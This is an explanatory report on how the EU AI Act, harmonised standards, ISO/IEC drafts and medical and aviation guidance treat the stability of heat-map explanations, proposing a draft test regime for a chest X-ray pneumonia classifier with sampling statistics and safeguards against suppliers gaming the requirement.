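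A certificate alone can't establish compliance with Article 14, because compliance depends on what people understand and do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not show whether oversight works, and experiments with real overseers, which take more resources and depend on the setting.

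### Does the robustness duty cover the explanation?

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but gives no figure for any of the three. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could in principle cover explanations.

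The EU AI Act's wording mostly points to the system's output. Under Article 15, systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties "to alter their use, outputs or performance". The article describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the model "make a mistake", but in Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks on explanations, the network still chose the right class. Articles 13 and 14 also distinguish the output from the information and tools that help people interpret it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, interprets the robustness and cybersecurity duties as requiring resilience against disruptions of performance.

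There is a reasonable case for a broader reading. The Act's definition of an AI system lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions only as examples of outputs, so a heat map that the system displays to a doctor could also count as one. Even if it doesn't, an attacker who moves the highlighted area from a tumour to healthy tissue may change how the doctor uses the system, and Article 15 protects the system's use as well as its outputs. The article also covers "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system, which might include a map that changes with ordinary sensor noise.

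The argument from use seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on calling the map an output. It works best when the provider supplies the explainer as part of the system. If the hospital adds its own explainer later, the provider can reasonably say that the map isn't part of the product. Even a provider who accepts the broader reading has no test to pass, because the system only has to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies.

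The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and these could settle the question.

### The right to an explanation

The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. The right applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

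The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers little of what engineers usually call safety-critical. It applies only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment, recruitment and emergency patient triage, and excludes that annex's entry on critical infrastructure. Medical devices and machinery come under a separate annex, so a patient can't use Article 86 to demand an explanation of an X-ray classifier's output just because the classifier is a high-risk medical device.

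Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. That may not require an attribution, but if a bank bases its explanation on one, instability could make the right to an explanation less useful. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that income was the main reason. The applicant corrects a trivial error elsewhere in the form, and the bank rejects the application again, this time citing length of employment. The applicant then has no fixed reason to challenge. A court might find that such explanations are not meaningful, but Article 86 contains no stability test.

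### When the duties apply

Articles 13 to 15 don't apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed them from 2 August 2026, mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, and according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it took effect on 27 July.

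The new dates depend on the kind of system, and some safety-critical products get their requirements through other laws.

| Kind of system | How the requirements reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit assessment | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under most EU product-safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | Directly, although the Commission may limit requirements that duplicate existing law | 2 August 2028 |
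| Machinery | Through new requirements in the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act | By 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in aviation | Through future aviation rules, which must take the AI Act's requirements into account | No fixed date |

The Act exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers can keep selling new units of the same model. If a provider sold the first unit of an X-ray classifier with an unstable heat map before August 2028 and has not changed the design significantly, a private clinic could buy the classifier after that date without either party having to meet the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

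The Omnibus didn't change the starting date of Article 86, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page lists as 2 August 2026. But on a literal reading, the right it grants may have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until then and the exemption for older systems covers deployers as well as providers.

### The European drafts

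Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these general duties into technical requirements. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and its *General FAQ* lists transparency, human oversight and robustness among the separate areas they must cover.

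The two bodies cover these subjects separately in a series called the AI trustworthiness framework, or EN 18229. The table shows the status of the series as listed by CEN, CENELEC and DIN, the German standards body.

| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Draft sent to national members for comment in May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | Draft expected in January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | Draft published on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October |
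| 4 | Accuracy | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| 5 | Robustness | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |

Part 2 used to cover accuracy and robustness, and some sources still use its old title, which can mislead readers. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* project page puts that title above a description of a standard on transparency, and a robustness guide from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, also uses it.

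Part 3 comes closest to covering heat maps. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on tools for interpreting outputs, training material for overseers and testing for automation bias. None of the headings mentions the stability of an explanation. The clause on supporting interpretation runs to about a page at most, which leaves little room for a detailed test.

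Under this division of the work, the group writing the robustness standard could regard explanations as a matter for transparency or oversight, while the people writing those parts could leave perturbation tests to the robustness standard. A stability requirement could then be left out, because it applies a robustness test to an interpretation tool and so needs both groups.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary procedure that lets them skip the final vote on delayed standards if the public comment stage goes well, and address the comments in the next version. If this procedure applies to Part 3, a request for a stability test might not affect the first edition.

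### International standards on robustness and explainability

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers formal methods for proving properties of neural networks, such as the interval bounds of Wicker and colleagues. According to CEN and CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* listing, it explains how to "select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties". A European version with identical content is listed as in development.

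Its companion on statistical methods is ISO/IEC 24029-3, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated as a draft for comment that December. The draft defines stability as the "ability of an AI system to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". By this definition, the two-sensor alarm is stable under the drift that reverses its attribution, because the alarm keeps sounding.

An engineer could apply the definition to an explanation by treating the heat map as the output, but complete invariance would be too strict because even a certified map may change slightly. Elsewhere, the draft includes the question of whether a system should keep its output unchanged under a perturbation or may change it "within a given limit". The second option allows for these small changes and has the same form as the bounds on attribution change.

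The draft leaves robustness thresholds to each developer, who must specify the perturbations, choose the thresholds and justify them in the documentation. A test must then show whether the network meets the thresholds in each part of its intended domain. The draft also recommends checking the network again if deployment changes its numerical precision. This matters for explanations too, because compression can alter the weights that determine a gradient.

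Its measures of robust behaviour include curvature analysis. Dombrowski and colleagues traced the fragility of gradient attributions to curvature, so a developer might be able to use some of the same measurements to assess both robust behaviour and the stability of attributions.

ISO and IEC cover explainability in a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025 as a technical specification, which requires less agreement than a full international standard. It describes methods for explaining AI systems and the aims these methods can serve for groups such as developers, users and regulators. Both lines of work use the vocabulary of ISO/IEC 22989, in which explainability means expressing the important factors behind a result in a way that people can understand, as attributions are meant to do.

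The two lines of work have little formal connection. The draft of 24029-3 builds on three other standards, which cover AI vocabulary, machine-learning systems and formal methods, but not on TS 6254. A company can therefore follow the robustness standards without testing any explanation.

### Guidance for aircraft and medical devices

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives explanations a more operational role. Its non-binding March 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. The paper describes explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system reaches its results, at the right level of detail and at the right time.

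Pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations during operation, while engineers and accident investigators need them during development or after an event. A certificate that takes minutes to compute might suit an investigator, but a pilot would need it computed in advance or almost instantly. The definition's closest term to stability is "reliable", which could equally mean that the explanation is correct.

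In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning medical devices. The principles define transparency as how clearly the relevant audiences, including patients and medical staff, receive appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic.

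The condition "when available" resembles "where applicable" in Article 13. A manufacturer can explain what a device is for and how well it performed without supplying an attribution for each scan. The principles therefore don't require heat maps, and they don't limit how much a map may change.

### What regulators would accept as evidence

Under these laws and guidelines, explanations are meant to help people act. An explanation should help a doctor use an output appropriately, an overseer recognise when to reject it, and a rejected applicant understand the decision. The evidence they call for is therefore mostly documentation, declared performance figures or tests with users. The ISO/IEC standards add proofs and statistical tests, but these apply to the network's behaviour rather than its explanations.

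A provider could include a stability certificate in the technical documentation, but a certificate and a user test establish different things. A trial using only ordinary scans might show that radiologists make fewer errors with a heat map, but it wouldn't reveal whether an invisible change to a scan could move the highlighted region. A certificate could rule out that movement for changes up to a stated size, but it wouldn't show that the map helps radiologists.

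## How a stability requirement could be written and tested

No standard yet tests whether an explanation is stable, but a regulator could write such a test for a particular device. The closest published proposal is by FDA staff. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scorecard that rates the explanations medical devices display on consistency under small changes to the input, plausibility (agreement with a specialist's markings), fidelity to the model, and usefulness to the doctor. In a demonstration on synthetic mammograms, lowering the X-ray dose or rotating the image noticeably changed the heat maps, while the model's accuracy stayed stable. The scorecard has no pass marks because each application has to define and justify its own.

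The draft below sets pass marks for a hypothetical device. A network checks chest X-rays for pneumonia, and the screen highlights the 5% of pixels that counted most toward its result. A doctor uses the highlighted region to decide which part of the lungs to inspect first. Each image has 224 by 224 grey pixels and covers an area 35 cm across, so a pixel is about 1.6 mm wide and the highlighted region has the area of a square about 8 cm across.

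### A draft requirement

| Clause | Draft text | What can meet it today |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and explainer | The certificate names the network's weights, the explainer, its settings and the image processing. The doctor sees the map that the certificate covers. | Any certificate, but a device certified by smoothing must display the smoothed map |
| 2. Decision | The map shows a doctor where to look for pneumonia. The smallest finding that matters is 2 cm wide. | No certificate; this needs clinical judgement |
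| 3. Stability measure | At least 80% of the highlighted pixels stay highlighted, and no new highlighted spot 2 cm wide appears. | Pixel-by-pixel certificates, or score ranges from interval bounds |
| 4. Perturbation set | The guarantee covers every change of up to seven grey levels per pixel, a limit taken from repeated scans. | Interval bounds, but only for small networks and pictures |
| 5. Confidence per case | The chance of a wrong certificate for a scan is at most 0.1%, counting all its pixels together. | Pixel-by-pixel certificates; interval bounds have no sampling error |
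| 6. Share of cases | The first 299 scans drawn at random from the intended patients all pass. | Any certificate with a pass or fail result |
| 7. Abstentions | A pixel or scan without a certificate counts as unstable. | Any certificate that allows abstention |
| 8. Faithfulness | The map passes separate tests of whether it follows what the network uses. | No stability certificate; deletion, randomisation and similar tests |
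| 9. Recertification | The certificate lapses when the scanner, the mix of patients or anything named in clause 1 changes. | New tests; bounds for small weight changes may cover some compression |

The 80% minimum in clause 3 follows from the 2 cm in clause 2. If a highlighted square 8 cm across slides sideways by 2 cm, it still covers 75% of its original area, so a shift that large fails. Another common measure, the shared area divided by the combined area of both regions, gives 60% for the same shift. With a pass mark of 70%, the shift would pass on the first measure and fail on the second.

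Researchers haven't agreed on a measure. Elangovan and Ting point to Quantus, a software toolkit with more than 35 measures of explanation quality, whose results depend heavily on which measure the user picks and how it is set up. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 proposed requirements for robustness audits. Most (83%) supported standardised metrics, but 11% opposed them, more than opposed any other requirement. Some respondents wanted common terms and reporting rules but a free choice of tools. Most respondents had no more than three years' experience of robustness assessment, and nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit. The requirements also concern AI systems in general and mention explanations mainly as an aid for auditors, with a warning that explanations can be unstable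 or misleading.

### Taking the radius from the scanner

The size of the changes a device must withstand depends on where hospitals use it, regardless of what a certifier can prove. To measure scanner noise, a technician can scan a phantom (a test object that imitates a chest) many times without moving it, then run every image through the device's own processing and compare the results in pairs.

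Suppose, for illustration, that the noise in each pixel is independent and has a standard deviation of one grey level on the scale from 0 to 255. Two repeat scans then differ by about

√(2 × 50,176) / 255 ≈ 1.24

in the l2 norm, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A radius of 1.25 would cover 99% of the pairs, but that is over twelve times the 0.10 that Anani and colleagues use by default. Their method could reach 1.25 with noise of σ = 0.5, half the range from black to white. Each certified pixel would then have to keep its label in more than 99.4% of all possible noisy copies, and proving this for 50,176 pixels at once would take about 2,850 sampled copies without a single dissenting vote.

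The l2 ball is also the wrong shape for this purpose, because it contains changes that scanner noise practically never makes. An attacker could use the whole radius of 1.25 to brighten one patch of 13 by 13 pixels, about 2 cm wide, by 25 grey levels. A good map ought to highlight that patch, since it might look like a real finding, but a guarantee over the whole ball would require the map not to highlight it.

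A limit on each pixel fits better. In 99% of the pairs with the same noise, no pixel differs by more than about seven grey levels, so clause 4 lets each pixel change by up to that amount. An attacker can therefore brighten the patch by only seven levels.

Interval bounds are designed for boxes. A pixel is certain to stay in the top 5% if its lowest possible score exceeds the highest possible scores of at least 95% of the pixels. Wicker and colleagues certified some chest X-ray explanations for a box almost this large, but their images were only 28 by 28 pixels. If such an image spanned 35 cm, each pixel would be 1.25 cm wide, which is too coarse to locate a 2 cm finding. No existing certifier seems able to meet both clauses 3 and 4 for full-size X-rays and a modern network.

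### From 299 scans to a population

A certificate for one scan doesn't show how often the device's maps are stable. An auditor can estimate this by drawing scans at random from the patients the device will serve. If exactly 99% of such scans would pass, the chance that 299 in a row all pass is

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495,

and if fewer would pass, the chance is smaller still. So if 299 of 299 randomly drawn cases pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of such cases are certifiable. An auditor who wants to allow one failure needs 473 scans, and two failures require 628. The auditor has to choose the number before the test begins.

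This is stricter for the supplier than it sounds. A device with a true pass rate of 99.5% would pass on all 299 scans only 22% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 99.9% would do so 74% of the time.

Some of the certificates may be wrong. If p is the share of scans whose maps are truly stable and α is the error rate of each certificate, the share of scans that pass is at most

p + (1 − p)·α,

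because only an unstable scan can receive a wrong certificate. With α = 0.001, a pass rate of 99% means that p is at least 0.989/0.999, or 98.999%. Even with α = 0.05, p would be at least 98.9%. The chance that at least one of the 299 certificates is wrong could be as high as 26%, but this matters only to someone who relies on every one of them. The calculation assumes fresh random noise for each scan, so the auditor should choose the random seed.

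The 99% is an average over the patients in the draw. Suppose 5% of the scans come from portable bedside machines, and the maps are stable for 95% of these scans and 99.95% of all others. The overall rate is 99.7%. If a hospital then uses the device on a ward where 60% of the scans are portable, the rate falls to 97.0%, even though the network is the same. The original test wouldn't have revealed this weakness. It would have included only about 15 portable scans, and even if all 15 passed, they would support a rate of only 82% for portable scans. If the requirement must hold for a particular group of patients or machines, the test needs 299 scans from that group.

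Software can check for such shifts without labelled data. Shakhovska and colleagues' system compares incoming data with the calibration data and abstains when the two differ too much, which cut prediction errors by 28%. A similar check could trigger clause 9, but only a new test would show whether the maps are still stable.

Updates to the network can move the highlighted region even when the diagnosis stays correct. Elangovan and Ting therefore want regulators to record the attribution method in each submission, check that hospitals use that method, and require new validation when it changes. They suggest using the change control plans that the FDA already accepts, in which a manufacturer describes planned changes and how it will test them.

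The population calculation also works without a worst-case certificate. For each of 299 randomly drawn scans, the auditor adds a fresh sample of noise recorded from the phantom, recomputes the map and checks it against clause 3. If all 299 pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 99% of repeat scans would pass. This re-scan test works with any explainer and needs no smoothing, so engineers could run it today. It covers only scanner noise, and an attacker could still find a change that moves the region. Differences in dose or in the patient's position need separate tests, like those of Lago and colleagues.

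### Passing without merit

A supplier could meet a carelessly written requirement with a map that is no use to the doctor.

| Shortcut | How it produces a pass | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant map | The screen always highlights the same part of the right lung. | Clause 8: the map must follow a finding that the tester moves |
| Heavy smoothing | The explainer sees so much noise that all scans look alike. | Clause 8: the tests use the displayed map and the network that makes the diagnosis |
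| Tiny radius | The certificate covers changes of a tenth of a grey level. | Clause 4: the limit comes from repeated scans |
| Coarse measure | The supplier compares maps on a grid of 5 cm cells, so the region can move several centimetres unnoticed. | Clause 3: the measure detects a shift of 2 cm |
| Dropped abstentions | The certifier refuses 101 of 400 scans, and the supplier reports 299 passes out of 299. | Clause 7: the result is 299 out of 400, which supports a rate of only 71% |
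| Repeated draws | A device with a true rate of 99% passes 5% of the time, so 14 attempts give it a better than even chance. | Clause 6: the first draw counts |
| Switched explainer | The supplier certifies one explainer and displays another. | Clause 1: the doctor sees the certified map |

To check clause 8, a tester could copy a patch of pneumonia from one scan into a healthy lung on another, first on the left and then on the right. If the network's output rises each time, the highlighted region should move with the patch. A constant map would fail, and a heavily smoothed one would fail if the noise added for smoothing hid the patch. An explainer that only highlights bright patches would pass, so the device also needs a model-randomisation test.

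Agreement with a radiologist's markings can't replace these tests. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the image background. A map that highlights this information is faithful to the classifier but implausible to a radiologist. However, they recommend testing plausibility before faithfulness, and an explanation that fails either stage doesn't go on to tests with doctors. A map that correctly exposes a fault in the network could therefore be rejected because it looks wrong to a radiologist. For this reason, the draft tests faithfulness separately and leaves out plausibility.

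### Do stable maps help doctors?

The case for any stability requirement assumes that stable heat maps lead to better decisions. No published study seems to have compared doctors' results with stable and unstable heat maps, so the evidence is indirect.

Lago and colleagues cite a study in which readers of medical images did worse when researchers deliberately showed them incorrect computer marks. This is a reason to prevent changes that move a highlighted region to the wrong place.

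A stable map could also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. Wagner and Schlippe surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), and 88% considered it important that AI explains its diagnosis. Across all the explanation methods tested, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses.

Instability can be a useful warning. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people agreed with a language model's wrong answers significantly less often when the explanations were inconsistent, although they still agreed 69.7% of the time. Those inconsistencies were in written text, where a reader can notice them, but a doctor who sees one heat map can't tell whether a slightly different scan would have produced another. The device could warn the doctor by showing uncertified pixels in grey.

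A direct trial would give doctors the same scans with no map, with a certified map, and with an unstable map of similar faithfulness. It would have to include scans that the network gets wrong, because a stable, convincing map could do the most damage there.

### What a test costs and who can run it

The computing time per scan depends mostly on the explainer. On a computer that handles 1,000 pictures per second, the re-scan test for RISE with 6,000 masks takes 12 seconds per scan, or about an hour for 299 scans. A pixel-by-pixel certificate with 100 noisy copies takes ten minutes per scan, or 50 hours in total. With the 2,850 copies needed for a radius of 1.25, it would take 59 days in total. Gradient methods and LRP take far less time because they need only a few passes through the network for each map.

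Anani and colleagues limited their experiments to 100 images because of the computation involved. Even if all 100 had passed a test like the one in clause 6, the result would have supported a pass rate of only 97%. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend narrowing the conclusion when money or time runs short, so a supplier with 100 scans would have to limit its claim to a 97% pass rate.

Outside auditors can run the re-scan test and the pixel-by-pixel certifier if they can submit pictures and see the resulting maps. The trust-region search of Dhurandhar and colleagues also needs only queries, and it can use stability as its quality score. But testing ten regions with 10,000 queries each would take 100,000 queries per scan. Auditors need the network's weights to use interval bounds or weight randomisation.

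A supplier who wants to keep the weights secret could let the auditor's software run in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides the model from the auditor. Shakhovska and colleagues list this option along with attested inference, in which the hardware provides evidence of which model produced an output. Attested inference would help with clause 1, because a hospital could check that its device still runs the certified network. If an auditor can't examine some part of the system, Owotogbe and colleagues want the report to state how this limits the conclusion.

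### A pass mark or a published figure

A regulator could make the whole draft binding, or it could require suppliers only to publish their results. The main argument for a binding threshold is that published figures are hard to use. Elangovan and Ting found that a network's stability score can change with the explainer, so a supplier could publish only the best score. Even when the figure is honest, a busy doctor has little time to interpret it. A binding threshold leaves the technical judgement to people who have time to make it, and it keeps the least stable maps off the market.

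Nobody has shown how much stability a doctor needs. The draft's figures of 80% and seven grey levels come from assumptions about one device, and a brain scanner or a skin camera would need different ones. If clause 4 became binding now, suppliers of full-size X-ray systems would have to remove their heat maps or persuade the regulator to accept a smaller radius that existing methods can certify. Removing the maps might be no great loss, because there is little evidence that they help. Shrinking the radius would be worse, because doctors would see a certified map whose guarantee doesn't cover ordinary scanner noise.

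For now, a regulator could make the re-scan test binding, with a pass mark that the supplier justifies for each device before testing begins. The clauses on the explainer, abstentions, faithfulness and recertification could also be binding, since none depends on better certifiers. The worst-case radius is better suited to disclosure, and suppliers should have to publish it even when it is zero. A regulator could set a minimum radius once certifiers can handle full-size scans and a trial with doctors has shown how far the highlighted region can move before their decisions get worse.
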